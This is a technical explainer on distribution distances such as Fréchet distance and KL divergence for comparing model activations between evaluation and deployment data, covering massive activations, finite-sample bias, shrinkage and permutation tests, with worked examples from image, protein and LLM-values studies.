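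KL divergence still splits into a mean term and a covariance term, but its mean term can change even when the means do not. For a single coordinate with means 1 apart and an evaluation variance of 1, the mean term is 0.5. If the testers add more varied prompts and the evaluation variance rises to 4, the mean term falls to 0.125, though the means are still 1 apart. The mean term of the Fréchet distance would stay at 1.

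Ignoring correlations can also make KL divergence too large. Suppose both data sets have covariance matrix A, with correlation +0.9, and the deployment mean moves by (1, 1). The full KL divergence is 0.53, but a diagonal version, which uses only the variances, gives 1.00 because it treats two nearly redundant coordinates as independent. For a move by (1, −1), the full value is 10 and the diagonal value is again 1.00. A diagonal KL divergence can therefore be too large or too small, whereas a diagonal Fréchet distance can err only by being too small.

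### A large direction and a small one

Suppose that an activation varies independently along two directions. From evaluation to deployment, the variance rises from 100 to 121 along the high-variance direction (standard deviation 10 to 11) and from 0.01 to 0.04 along the low-variance one (standard deviation 0.1 to 0.2). The high-variance direction contributes 1 to the Fréchet distance, and the low-variance direction contributes 0.01. Their contributions to the KL divergence of deployment from evaluation are 0.01 and 0.81, respectively.

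The Fréchet distance ranks the two directions by how far the activations have to move along each. This is the relevant ranking if whatever uses the activation gives both directions similar weight. For example, if the risk score is the sum of the two coordinates, its variance rises from 100.01 to 121.04, almost entirely because of the large direction.

The KL ranking orders directions by how unusual deployment inputs would look to someone who knew only the evaluation data. It is more useful if problems start at a fixed number of evaluation standard deviations. With a threshold at three standard deviations, the share of inputs above it grows from evaluation to deployment by about 2.4-fold along the large direction and about 49-fold along the small one.

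Which ranking better reflects the risk depends on how later layers use the two directions. A direction with little variance may carry a signal that later layers amplify, or it may carry only noise.

### Whitening and standardising

An analyst can also rescale the activations before computing the Fréchet distance. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening multiplies the vectors by the inverse square root of a covariance matrix, so that data with that covariance matrix become uncorrelated, with variance 1 in every direction. The two methods have the same effect on the large and small directions because those directions are uncorrelated. With the evaluation data as the reference, the Fréchet distance becomes 0.01 for the large direction and 1 for the small one, which reverses the original ranking.

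The two methods differ when coordinates are correlated. In the opposite-correlation pair, every coordinate already has variance 1, so standardising changes nothing and the Fréchet distance stays at 2.26. Whitening by the evaluation covariance gives the deployment cloud variances of 19 and 1/19, and the distance rises to

(√19 − 1)² + (1 − 1/√19)² = 11.88

The choice of reference covariance matrix for whitening matters as much as the method. The average of A and B is the identity, so whitening by it leaves the distance at 2.26. Whitening each data set by its own covariance matrix reduces the distance to 0, since both data sets then have the identity as their covariance matrix. A distance reported on whitened data therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference was used.

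| Measure | Opposite correlations | Variance 100 to 121 | Variance 0.01 to 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 2.26 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Fréchet distance after whitening by the evaluation covariance | 11.88 | 0.01 | 1 |
| KL divergence of deployment from evaluation | 8.53 | 0.0097 | 0.81 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.83 | 0.0023 | 0.11 |
| Affine-invariant distance | 4.16 | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

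After whitening by the evaluation covariance, the Fréchet covariance term nearly equals the KL divergence for small changes. If a variance goes from 1 to 1 + δ, both are about δ²/4. The mean terms differ by a factor of two.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, compared an image classifier's activations on clean and corrupted photographs. The raw Fréchet distance depended mainly on features with large values, such as those in the first layer, so they also computed a version divided by the variances from the clean images. Their third measure was the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. All three measures showed most of the shift in the first and last layers, but the raw distance followed a different pattern across the layers from the other two. They used only diagonal covariance matrices,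 so they standardised the features but did not whiten them, and they expected full matrices to improve the estimates.

### A few very large coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates of the activation, called massive activations, are far larger than the rest. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found them in 20 of the 24 models in their main analysis. They used a criterion from earlier work, which requires a value to exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates in the same token's vector. The number of parameters did not explain the size of the largest values, which stayed below about 1,000 in the Qwen3.5 models and reached nearly 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

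Chen and colleagues recorded a value of 43,008 in a vector from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two language models that Ponde and colleagues used. The median size of the vector's coordinates was 5.94. If the other 2,879 coordinates were all that size, changing the largest one by 1% would move the vector farther than setting all the others to 0.

Large values do not affect a distance if they are the same in both data sets. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations are nearly constant, sit at fixed coordinates and occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. But when activations are averaged over tokens, even a constant value can produce different averages if prompt lengths differ. Suppose that one coordinate equals 43,008 at the first token of every prompt and is close to 0 elsewhere. Its average is about 430 for a prompt of 100 tokens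 and 108 for one of 400. If testers write 100-token prompts and users write 400-token prompts, this coordinate alone adds about 104,000 to the Fréchet distance.

The choice of layer may reduce the problem. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a recurring property of massive activations, which is that they appear only in intermediate layers, so the final-layer averages that Ponde and colleagues used should be less affected. Those averages could still be affected, since *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites work on unusually large coordinates in last layers too.

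Such coordinates can also dominate the covariance term. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the largest activations in several models with the number of directions needed to account for most of the variance. In models whose middle layers had very large activations, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. Models whose activations grew gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, needed hundreds of directions. A Fréchet distance at a middle layer of the first kind of model may therefore reflect little more than one or two directions.

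The dominant coordinate may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared activations for sentences with and without a negation marker to study how models represent negation. In the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, a single coordinate accounted for 84% to 93% of the squared length of the resulting direction. Adding this direction to a model's activations could make the model insert a negation in a translation, and subtracting it could make the model remove one. Setting the large coordinate to 0 and restoring the direction's original length changed the success rate by only about half a percentage point on average. In the Qwen and Llama models, no coordinate accounted for more than 3.8% of the squared length.

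This is good evidence that a large mean term can come mostly from a coordinate that is irrelevant to a given behaviour, but it does not show that deleting the coordinate is safe in general. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes massive activations as built-in biases that influence which tokens a model attends to, so changing one could affect other behaviour.

A simple check is to compute the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured this share in 19 models that turn text into vectors, and tested how well cosine similarity, which compares the angle between two vectors, matched human labels of sentence similarity and related judgements. In the nine models where the share was above 1%, the best alternative measure improved the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average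 over cosine similarity. In the other ten, the gain was only 0.001. Across all 19, the correlation between share and gain was 0.95. The paper compared pairs of sentences, not whole data sets, so its 1% cut-off is only a rough guide for Fréchet distances.

Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine similarity's performance in the affected models, though Parupudi cautions that this also removes any other information in those directions. Standardising keeps every coordinate but helps only with those that vary a lot. If a coordinate has a mean of 43,008 and a standard deviation of 43, a 1% shift in its mean is ten standard deviations, so standardised distances and KL divergence would both be very large.

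### When a covariance matrix has no inverse

KL divergence between Gaussians requires evaluation data that vary in every direction. At correlations of +1 and −1, where the two ellipses become crossed lines and the Fréchet distance is 4, the evaluation covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 0, so it has no inverse. Wu notes that KL divergence is undefined when the first distribution gives positive probability to a region where the second gives none. By convention, it is then infinite. The Bhattacharyya and affine-invariant distances between the crossed lines are also infinite.

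Language-model activations have this problem whenever a sample has fewer inputs than coordinates. With 520 prompts and 2,880 coordinates per activation, the sample has no variance in at least 2,361 directions. A second sample of 520 prompts from the same source would almost certainly vary in some of those directions, so the KL divergence between Gaussians fitted to the two samples would be infinite even though the source had not changed.

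Directions with a tiny variance cause a milder form of the same problem. A change in variance from 0.000001 to 0.0001 adds 47.2 to the KL divergence and less than 0.0001 to the Fréchet distance. Rounding errors in the stored activations could cause a change in variance that small.

Adding a small variance to every direction makes the KL divergence finite, but the result depends heavily on the amount added. For the crossed lines, adding 0.1 gives a divergence of 9.5, and adding 0.01 gives 99.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two, is always finite. However, a mixture of two different Gaussians is not itself Gaussian, so this divergence has no simple formula in terms of their means and covariances. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also equals ln 2, or about 0.69, for any two distributions that do not overlap, however far apart they are.

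## Generated photographs and model values: two measured differences in spread

Most of the covariance matrices so far came from constructed examples. Two studies from 2026 computed the Fréchet distance on measured data and examined its mean and covariance terms separately. One compared generated images with photographs, and the other compared language models' answers to a values survey with people's answers. Neither compared evaluation data with deployment data, so their results don't show how large that difference usually is, but they do show what an analyst can learn by separating the two terms.

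### Dividing the distance among directions

In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) divide the Fréchet distance among directions in the feature space. The Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the displacement x − y between a point x and its partner y under the optimal transport map. They define the directional Fréchet distance for a unit vector w as the average squared displacement along w.

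By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared components along any full set of perpendicular directions. This still holds after averaging, so the directional distances add up to the Fréchet distance for any such set.

The directional distance along any direction w is wᵀMw, where M is the average of (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ. The diagonal entries of M are the average squared displacements along each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries are the average products of the displacements along two coordinates. The points move most along the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is the directional distance along it.

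For the ellipse with variances 4 and 1 and its copy turned by 45°, M has rows (0.316, −0.156) and (−0.156, 0.629). The directional distances along the two coordinates are 0.316 and 0.629, which add up to the Fréchet distance of 0.945. The eigenvalues of M, 0.694 and 0.251, have the same sum, so the top eigenvector accounts for 73% of the distance.

But the two clouds have the same mean and the same variance (1.44) along that eigenvector. The points move along it because its correlation with the perpendicular direction changes from −0.47 to +0.47. Lee and Kim point out that a directional distance can be larger than the distance between the two clouds' projections onto that direction, but never smaller. The mean and variance along a direction therefore can't fully explain its share of the distance.

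M also has a mean part and a covariance part. With Δ for the difference between the means, A for the covariance matrix of the starting cloud, T for the matrix in the transport map and I for the identity,

M = ΔΔᵀ + (I − T)A(I − T)

The mean part is concentrated in one direction, that of Δ, while the covariance part can spread over as many directions as there are coordinates. A mean shift can therefore come first in a ranking of directions even when the total covariance term is much larger.

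### Stable Diffusion images and COCO photographs

Lee and Kim generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the captions of 30,000 photographs in the COCO collection. They measured a Fréchet Inception Distance of 14.6 between the generated images and the photographs, using 2,048 features per image. The top three eigenvectors of M account for 30.3% of this distance.

| Direction | Share of the distance | How the generated images differ | Name | Cosine |
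|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.0% | Mean shifted by 0.69 standard deviations | Simple composition | 0.74 |
| Second | 3.8% | 0.56 times the variance of the photographs | Brightness, weather, indoor or outdoor setting | 0.49 |
| Third | 2.5% | 1.16 times the variance of the photographs | Food | 0.40 |

The shift of 0.69 is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Generated images tend to show one clear subject, while COCO photographs show a cluttered scene. The means coincide along the second and third directions.

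Lee and Kim named the eigenvectors through a separate procedure. They wrote descriptions of the opposite ends of 24 photographic concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to find the 10% of photographs closest to each description. The difference between the average Inception features of these two groups gave a direction for the concept. They then approximated each eigenvector as a weighted sum of a few concept directions.

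The cosine measures how closely the approximation aligns with the eigenvector, with 1 for a perfect match. Its square is the fraction of the eigenvector's squared length that the named concepts capture. That fraction is 55% for the first direction, 24% for the second and 16% for the third. For the third, the CLIP concepts reached a cosine of only 0.17, so Lee and Kim turned to the object categories that Inception learned to recognise. The best matches included Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito, which "food" describes only loosely. The first direction's name, "simple composition", has better support, but the concept direction for it alone accounts for only 10.9% of the distance, less than half of the eigenvector's 24.0%.

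The first direction almost coincides with the difference between the means (cosine 0.99), and 85% of its directional distance is the mean part. These figures imply that the mean term is about 21% of the whole distance and the covariance term about 79%. Most of the distance therefore comes from small differences in spread and correlation along a great many directions, though some of this may be sampling error. An analyst who looked only at the first direction might wrongly conclude that generated images differ from photographs mainly in their average.

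The variance ratios do not fully explain the shares either. A ratio of 1.16 means the standard deviation is only 8% larger. That increase alone would produce 2.5% of 14.6 only if the variance along the third direction were about 60, but the figures for the first direction imply a variance of about 6 there. Changed correlations probably account for much of the third direction's share, as in the example of the turned ellipse.

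Stable Diffusion makes an image by removing noise in a series of steps. More steps reduce numerical error and raise the images' scores from ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences. But when Lee and Kim increased the steps from 15 to 50, the distance to the COCO photographs rose. Two-thirds of the rise was along the first direction, where the shift in the mean grew from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations. The contribution of the about 440 highest-ranked directions to the distance rose by 1.62 times the total increase. The contribution of the other 1,600 fell by 0.62 times that amount, because the variance of the generated images shrank slightly along them.

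Across six reference collections, extra steps in the generator moved the average generated image in roughly the same direction. The distance to the reference rose for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, fell for two collections of portraits, and hardly changed for MJHQ-30K, a collection chosen for its aesthetic quality. Each comparison used images generated from that collection's own captions, so the generated images varied along with the references.

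### The choice of features

These results all describe differences between Inception features. When Lee and Kim repeated the COCO comparison with DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, the first direction was again related to simple composition. Its share fell from 24.0% to 14.0% and the cosine from 0.74 to 0.41, while the shift in the mean grew to 2.2 standard deviations. The main qualitative finding therefore held for a second set of features, though the direction matched its name less closely.

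In their video experiment, the ranking itself changed. They distorted 2,048 real clips in two ways. One version had the same distortion in every frame of a clip, which changed its appearance. The other had a new distortion drawn for each frame, so the clip also flickered. They used features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions, and from VideoMAE-v2, a network first trained on unlabelled video. They took the ten directions that best separated the first version from the originals as "appearance" directions, and the ten that best separated the two distorted versions as "flicker" directions. Then they measured how much of the distance between the flickering clips and the originals lay along each set.

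| Features and distortion | Share along appearance directions | Share along flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, motion blur | 66.3% | 27.3% |
| I3D, elastic distortion | 64.8% | 49.5% |
| VideoMAE-v2, motion blur | 18.1% | 61.2% |
| VideoMAE-v2, elastic distortion | 28.2% | 55.3% |

Most of the distance lies along the appearance directions with I3D and along the flicker directions with VideoMAE-v2. The two sets of directions overlap, so one row adds up to more than 100%. The result for motion blur held when Lee and Kim removed the overlap from either set. With elastic distortion, the ordering for I3D depended on which set they removed the overlap from.

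For clips from ModelScope, a video generator, the appearance share on the motion-blur directions was about twice the flicker share with I3D (29% and 15%) and nearly equal to it with VideoMAE-v2 (9.5% and 9.6%). But the two sets of directions together accounted for only 18% to 38% of the distance between generated and real clips. Most of the difference was of some other kind, which the artificial distortions did not cover. An analyst who builds directions from expected differences between test and real prompts could also miss most of the actual difference.

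A low distance in one feature space may also hide a difference that is plain in another. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) studied generated faces in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. Inception learned to sort images into ImageNet's categories, none of which is for faces or people. When they mapped which parts of the images most affected the distance, they often found seat belts, bow ties and other objects outside the face.

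They then lowered the distance without changing any images. From 250,000 generated faces, they drew 50,000 using probabilities adjusted to minimize the distance. It fell 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, but the faces did not look clearly better. For the same selection, the distance fell 37% with features from another ImageNet classifier, 13% with features from SwAV, which was trained without ImageNet's labels, and 4% with CLIP features. Some of this pattern is expected because the selection used Inception features. Even so, the results are strong evidence that most of the improvement was specific to features tied to ImageNet.

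This can also happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2, the generator behind these faces, with Projected FastGAN, which was trained using a network pretrained on ImageNet. The two had similar Fréchet Inception Distances, but the faces from Projected FastGAN were visibly more distorted, and only the CLIP-based distance reflected this. The Fréchet Inception Distance also depends on the version of Inception used. For the same generator, the TensorFlow version gave 5.30 and the PyTorch version 3.69.

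An evaluator could make a similar mistake by choosing test prompts that lower the distance to deployment data at one layer of a model. It would be safer to check the result with a representation that wasn't used to choose the prompts, such as a text embedding from an unrelated model.

Lee and Kim's protein experiment shows that an obvious difference between two datasets may contribute little to the distance between them. They compared 467 protein structures from a generator called La-Proteina with 4,943 real ones. The generator heavily favoured alpha helices over beta sheets, the two main building blocks of proteins, and 58% of its structures had no beta sheet. The direction that separates mainly-alpha from mainly-beta proteins accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, although earlier work had partly attributed the distance to this imbalance. One other direction accounted for 66%. Lee and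 Kim named it "structural regularity" because the generated structures had fewer irregular stretches, known as coils.

These shares make the two explanations look easier to separate than they are. The helix direction has a cosine of −0.96 with the coil direction and −0.98 with the alpha-versus-beta direction, so the coil and alpha-versus-beta directions lie within about 30° of each other. The numbers are sound, but "too regular" and "too few beta sheets" may not be distinct faults in these features.

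Along the next two directions, the means coincide, but the generated structures have only 0.05 and 0.16 times the variance of real ones. For instance, the generated proteins are nearly identical in how evenly their backbones are spaced, while real proteins vary. These two directions account for 14% and 4% of the distance, and a comparison of means would miss almost all of that contribution.

### Language models' values and people's values

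A language model could likewise give the average human answer to questions about values while varying far less than people do. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as one reason to compare whole distributions. The other is that a model could be close to the human mean and still have a different covariance structure. The paper's results, however, were mostly about the mean.

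The researchers gave 106 language models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which about 95,000 people answered between 2017 and 2022. They asked each question in 625 contexts, which combined four kinds of situational pressure, such as economic hardship or social norms, at five levels each, so each model received about 150,000 questions. For each context, the researchers calculated a model's scores on ten basic values, including power, tradition and benevolence, from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They scored the survey respondents on the same ten values.

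They then fitted a Gaussian to each model and to each national group of people and computed the 2-Wasserstein distance between them. They split the squared distance into a "location shift" (the mean term) and "structural dispersion" (the covariance term).

The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, before squaring. Most models were farther than that from even their closest country. About 91.9% of the squared gap came from the mean term. In the study's main table, the model closest to the global human mean was a 7-billion-parameter version of Hunyuan, at 0.410, and the farthest was Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 1.505.

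Zhang and colleagues also compared total variance. Only 11 of the 21 models they counted varied less than any national group of people, although they write that this is true of models in general. The separate dispersion figures in the study's main table cannot serve as variances in the Fréchet formula because they come from a two-dimensional map of the data.

A national group's scores vary because its members disagree, whereas a model's scores vary because its answers depend on the context. Averaging over answer probabilities removes the randomness of single answers from the models' scores but not from people's, so some of the models' low variance may come from the method. The ten scores are also only one possible choice of features. Five language models, four of which were among the models under test, decided by majority vote which values each question measures. All five linked the importance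 of friends to both stimulation and conformity, but another scheme might not.

The covariance term's share of about 8% is compatible with a large difference in spread between models and people. Suppose people's scores on one value have a standard deviation of 0.15, a model's have 0.05, and the means are 0.4 apart. The mean term is 0.4² = 0.16 and the covariance term is (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.01. The covariance term is only 6% of the total, although the model's variance is a ninth of people's. When the means are this far apart, the size of the covariance term and the ratio of the variances describe the difference in spread better than the share does.

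The Fréchet distance also limits the penalty for too little variance. If a model always gave the average human answer, the mean term would be 0 and the covariance term would equal people's total variance. A model with the same mean and twice people's standard deviation in every direction would be equally far away. The KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's has no such limit. If test data vary less than deployment data in every direction, the covariance term cannot exceed the deployment data's total variance.

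## Two samples from one distribution: how many data points the covariance term needs

Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly. The Fréchet distance between them is therefore positive even when the true distance is 0, and differences in separate directions add up rather than cancel. The average amount by which the sample distance exceeds the true distance is its finite-sample bias.

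Suppose an analyst draws two samples of n points each from a single d-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates are independent and have variance 1. In each coordinate, a sample mean has variance 1/n, so the difference between the two means has variance 2/n. Summing over the d coordinates gives an expected mean term of 2d/n.

For the covariance term, write the two sample covariance matrices as I + H₁ and I + H₂, where I is the identity matrix and H₁ and H₂ hold the sampling errors. When H is small, the square root of I + H is close to I + H/2. The covariance term is then approximately the sum of the squared entries of (H₁ − H₂)/2. The sampling error has variance 2/n for each variance and 1/n for each covariance, so each of the d diagonal entries contributes (2/n + 2/n)/4 = 1/n, and each of the d(d − 1) off-diagonal entries contributes (1/n + 1/n)/4 = 1/(2n). The expected covariance term is

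d/n + d(d − 1)/(2n) = d(d + 1)/(2n)

The derivation assumes that d/n is small. For d = 100 and n = 1,000, the mean term is 0.2 and the covariance term is about 5.05. The covariance term therefore makes up 96% of the distance, and an analyst who compared the two terms might conclude that the spread had changed, even though both samples came from the same distribution.

Each sample needs about 50 × (d + 5) points to keep the total bias below 1% of the total variance. For activations with d = 4,096 coordinates, this is about 205,000 points per sample, far more than the 520 prompts in AdvBench.

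Doubling both samples halves the bias. *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance* (2015) shows that this rate holds for Gaussians in any number of dimensions. When the two distributions are equal, n times the estimated distance converges to a fixed distribution as the sample size n grows, and the dimension affects only the constants.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Activations do not have the same variance in every direction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, derive the leading error for general covariance matrices when one distribution is known and the other is sampled. With two samples of n points from the same distribution, the error doubles. If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the expected covariance term is approximately

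(1/n) × [sum of all λᵢ + 2 × sum over pairs of λᵢλⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ)]

If every λ is 1, this is again d(d + 1)/(2n). Inside the brackets, each pair of eigenvalues adds less than twice the smaller one, so directions with little variance add little bias.

If the eigenvalues halve at each step (50, 25, 12.5 and so on), 100 directions again have a total variance of 100. With 1,000 points per sample, the expected covariance term is then 0.25 instead of 5.05. Adding more directions to this sequence would hardly change the term.

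When the eigenvalues decline more slowly, the required sample size falls by less. If the k-th of 4,096 eigenvalues is 1/k, keeping the bias below 1% of the total variance takes about 64,000 points per sample, compared with 205,000 when the eigenvalues are equal.

The effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, is a common summary of how fast the eigenvalues fall. It is about 2 in the first example and 9 in the second. *Sharper dimension-free bounds on the Frobenius distance* (2023) cites a result by Vershynin that the accuracy of a sample covariance matrix depends on the effective rank, not on the number of coordinates, if the data lie near a low-dimensional subspace. Even with an effective rank of 9, a few thousand points may not be enough for the Fréchet distance, because it compares standard deviations, which fall more slowly than variances. A direction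 with a hundredth of the largest variance still has a tenth of the largest standard deviation, so the many small directions matter more to this distance than to the error in the covariance matrix.

Massive activations can also make the bias look harmless. If one coordinate has most of the variance, the bias may be a small share of the total variance, but the remaining coordinates still contribute as much bias as they would without that coordinate. An analyst looking for a change in those remaining coordinates should compare the bias with their variance alone.

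### Fewer points than dimensions

If n is no larger than d, the sample covariance matrix is singular (it has no inverse), and the KL divergence is usually infinite, as in the earlier example with 520 prompts. The Fréchet distance remains finite, but it mostly measures how the directions in which the two samples vary differ. For two samples of 520 points from a Gaussian with 2,880 independent coordinates of variance 1, the expected covariance term is about 3,700, which is more than the distribution's total variance of 2,880. The small-d/n formula fails here because it gives about 8,000, while the covariance term can't exceed the sum of the two total variances, 5,760.

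A covariance matrix can be singular even with enough data, because the distribution itself may have no variance in some directions. Chen, Li and colleagues simulated pairs of Gaussians that varied in only 25%, 50% or 75% of their directions. The errors followed broadly the same pattern as for Gaussians that varied in every direction. The error in the Fréchet distance depends on the number of points relative to the number of directions in which the data vary.

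### Equal sample sizes

The easiest precaution is to use the same number of points in every comparison. This makes the biases similar but not equal, because the bias depends on the distribution as well as on n.

In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) trained two image generators with the same architecture independently of each other and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance of each at many sample sizes. Which generator had the lower distance depended on the sample size. Chong and Forsyth recommend never comparing generators by distances computed from finite samples, even when the samples are the same size.

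The same can happen with test prompts. Suppose the deployment data have 100 independent coordinates with variance 1, and are so plentiful that their sampling error is negligible. One set of 200 test prompts comes from this distribution. Another set of 200 comes from a distribution that differs only in having a standard deviation of 0.95 in every coordinate. The true distances are 0 and 0.25, but the expected estimates are about 14.1 and 13.7. The narrower test set appears closer to deployment because less varied data produce less sampling error.

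It is useful to keep sample sizes the same across comparisons, but the two samples within a comparison can differ in size. With n evaluation points and m deployment points drawn from the same d-dimensional unit-variance Gaussian, the bias in the covariance term is about d(d + 1)/4 × (1/n + 1/m). If m is much larger than n, discarding deployment data until the two are equal would nearly double the bias.

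### Extrapolating to an infinite sample

The bias of the mean term is easy to remove. It is the sum of each sample's total variance divided by its number of points, so one can estimate both amounts and subtract them. The covariance term has no equally simple correction. Chong and Forsyth cite a proof by Bińkowski and colleagues that no estimator of the Fréchet distance is unbiased for every distribution at a fixed sample size.

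Chong and Forsyth's solution uses the fact that the bias is nearly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of generated images. They generate 50,000 images and choose 15 evenly spaced sample sizes from 5,000 to 50,000. For each size, they shuffle the images, take that many and compute the distance to a fixed set of real images. They then fit a straight line to the 15 distances as a function of 1/N and read off its value at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an infinite sample.

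In the example with 100 dimensions, halving the number of points per sample from 1,000 to 500 doubles the expected distance from about 5.25 to about 10.5. Twice the first distance minus the second is therefore 0, the true distance.

Chong and Forsyth could not observe an infinite sample, so they tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the distance for 100,000. Over 50 runs, the predictions were close to the actual values. They reduced the noise further by giving the generators evenly spread random inputs, which an analyst working with logged prompts cannot do. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), which compares tests for validating generators in the sciences, uses the extrapolated distance as one of its test statistics.

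A straight line fits poorly if the smallest samples have too few points for the dimension. Chen, Li and colleagues showed this with two Gaussians in 5,000 dimensions whose true distance was 5. They treated one Gaussian as known, drew 100,000 points from the other, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37.86 | 0.01 |
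| Extrapolation with a straight line | −9.13 | 0.03 |
| Extrapolation with a quadratic curve | 6.92 | 0.03 |
| Extrapolation with a cubic curve | 4.75 | 0.04 |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing | 4.90 | 0.12 |

The leading-order formula predicts a bias of 32.7 for the uncorrected estimate, and the observed bias was 32.9. The standard deviation was only 0.01, so repeating the measurement would give almost the same wrong answer each time.

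The straight line gives a negative distance because the smallest sample in the fit had only 5,000 points, equal to the number of dimensions. If the bias were exactly proportional to 1/N, it would be 20 × 32.9, or about 657, at that size. The formula for large random matrices that the paper uses in its proofs gives about 790. This larger bias makes the line too steep, so at 1/N = 0 it is far below the true distance.

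Relative Taylor Debiasing, the paper's new method, uses part of the sample for a rough estimate of the covariance matrix and separate batches of the rest to remove the bias from the distance. Squaring a noisy estimate produces bias because the noise is multiplied by itself. Multiplying two estimates from separate batches avoids this because their errors are independent and average out. For a fixed error, the number of points the method needs grows in proportion to d, compared with d² for the uncorrected estimate and d^1.5 for the straight line. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that no method can achieve slower growth.

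They also tried the methods on seven image generators, using 300,000 images from each to approximate the true distances, which ranged from 0.33 to 1.96. With 10,000 images, the uncorrected estimate was off by 3.59 on average, more than the largest true distance. With 50,000, it was still off by 0.63. A quadratic extrapolation that gave less weight to the noisier small samples reduced the error at 10,000 images to 0.14. Relative Taylor Debiasing was the most accurate method at 50,000 images, with an error of 0.08, but at 10,000 its error was 101.6. The paper attributes this failure to having too few points to estimate the covariance well.

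Lee and Kim computed a distance of 14.6 between COCO photographs and generated images, using 30,000 captions and the same kind of features. In the seven-generator experiment, the uncorrected error was 1.11 with 30,000 generated images and a fixed reference. If the COCO features have a similar spread, sampling error in both sets of images would account for about 2.2 of the 14.6. That is too little to explain most of the covariance term, but it could explain a good part of the contribution from the smaller directions.

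Extrapolation takes little compute, but even the smallest sample must have many more data points than dimensions. Chong and Forsyth's smallest sample had 5,000 images, about 2.4 times the 2,048 Inception features. The same ratio for 4,096 coordinates would require at least 10,000 prompts, and few hand-written test sets contain that many.

### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Shrinkage makes a covariance matrix less extreme by averaging it with a simpler one, usually a multiple of the identity with the same total variance. If the simpler matrix has weight α, the result is

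(1 − α) × sample covariance + α × average variance × I

Any positive α makes the KL divergence finite, just as adding a small variance to every direction does. In the example with 100 independent coordinates, α = 0.5 halves the sampling errors and reduces the expected covariance term from 5.05 to about 1.26.

Shrinkage also reduces real differences. For the pair with correlations +0.9 and −0.9, α = 0.5 shrinks the correlations to +0.45 and −0.45, and the Fréchet distance falls from 2.26 to 0.43. In this case the true distance falls by a larger proportion than the bias does.

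Shrinkage can also create a false difference between data sets. Automatic methods set α from the data and typically shrink small samples more. Suppose both data sets have a correlation of 0.9, but the method sets α to 0.5 for a small evaluation set and 0.05 for a large deployment set. The correlations become 0.45 and 0.855, and the Fréchet distance between the data sets becomes 0.16. Using the same α for both avoids this.

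### Projecting on fewer directions

An analyst can also compare the data along k chosen directions instead of all d coordinates. If the variances along these directions are equal, the expected covariance term falls to k(k + 1)/(2n). Reducing 4,096 coordinates to 50 would cut the number of points needed per sample for a 1% bias from 205,000 to about 2,750, but the comparison would miss any difference outside those 50 directions.

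The analyst should choose the directions using data that is not part of the comparison, because otherwise the choice can favour directions where the two samples differ by chance. In the example with 100 dimensions and 1,000 points per sample, one sample typically has about 2.5 times the variance of the other along some direction, even though both come from the same distribution. In two fresh samples, the variance ratio along that direction would usually be between 0.9 and 1.1.

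Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance, is a common way to choose which directions to keep. An analyst could run it on an earlier month of deployment data and keep the top 50. This works well if the change affects those directions, but it may miss a direction that matters for harm but has little variance. An analyst who already suspects a particular direction can include it in advance, which adds almost no bias.

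### A permutation test

A permutation test shows how large a distance chance alone produces, without a formula for the bias. Its starting assumption is that the two data sets come from the same distribution, in which case the labels "evaluation" and "deployment" are arbitrary and reshuffling them should make no systematic difference. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the layer, the pooling rule, the distance and any shrinkage or projection before looking at the result.
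2. Compute the distance between the evaluation and deployment data.
3. Pool the two data sets and group together items that are not independent, such as all conversations of one user or all prompts written from one template.
4. Reassign the labels at random, moving each group as a whole and keeping the number of groups with each label the same. Compute the distance again, repeating any step that used the labels.
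5. Repeat this 999 times. The p-value is 1 plus the number of reshuffled distances at least as large as the original one, divided by 1,000.

The bias affects both the original and the reshuffled distances, so it does not cause false alarms. It also need not hide a real difference. In the example with 100 dimensions and 1,000 points per sample, reshuffled distances would average about 5.25, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A true distance of 0.5 would raise the estimate to about 5.75, so the test would almost always detect it, even though the bias is about ten times as large.

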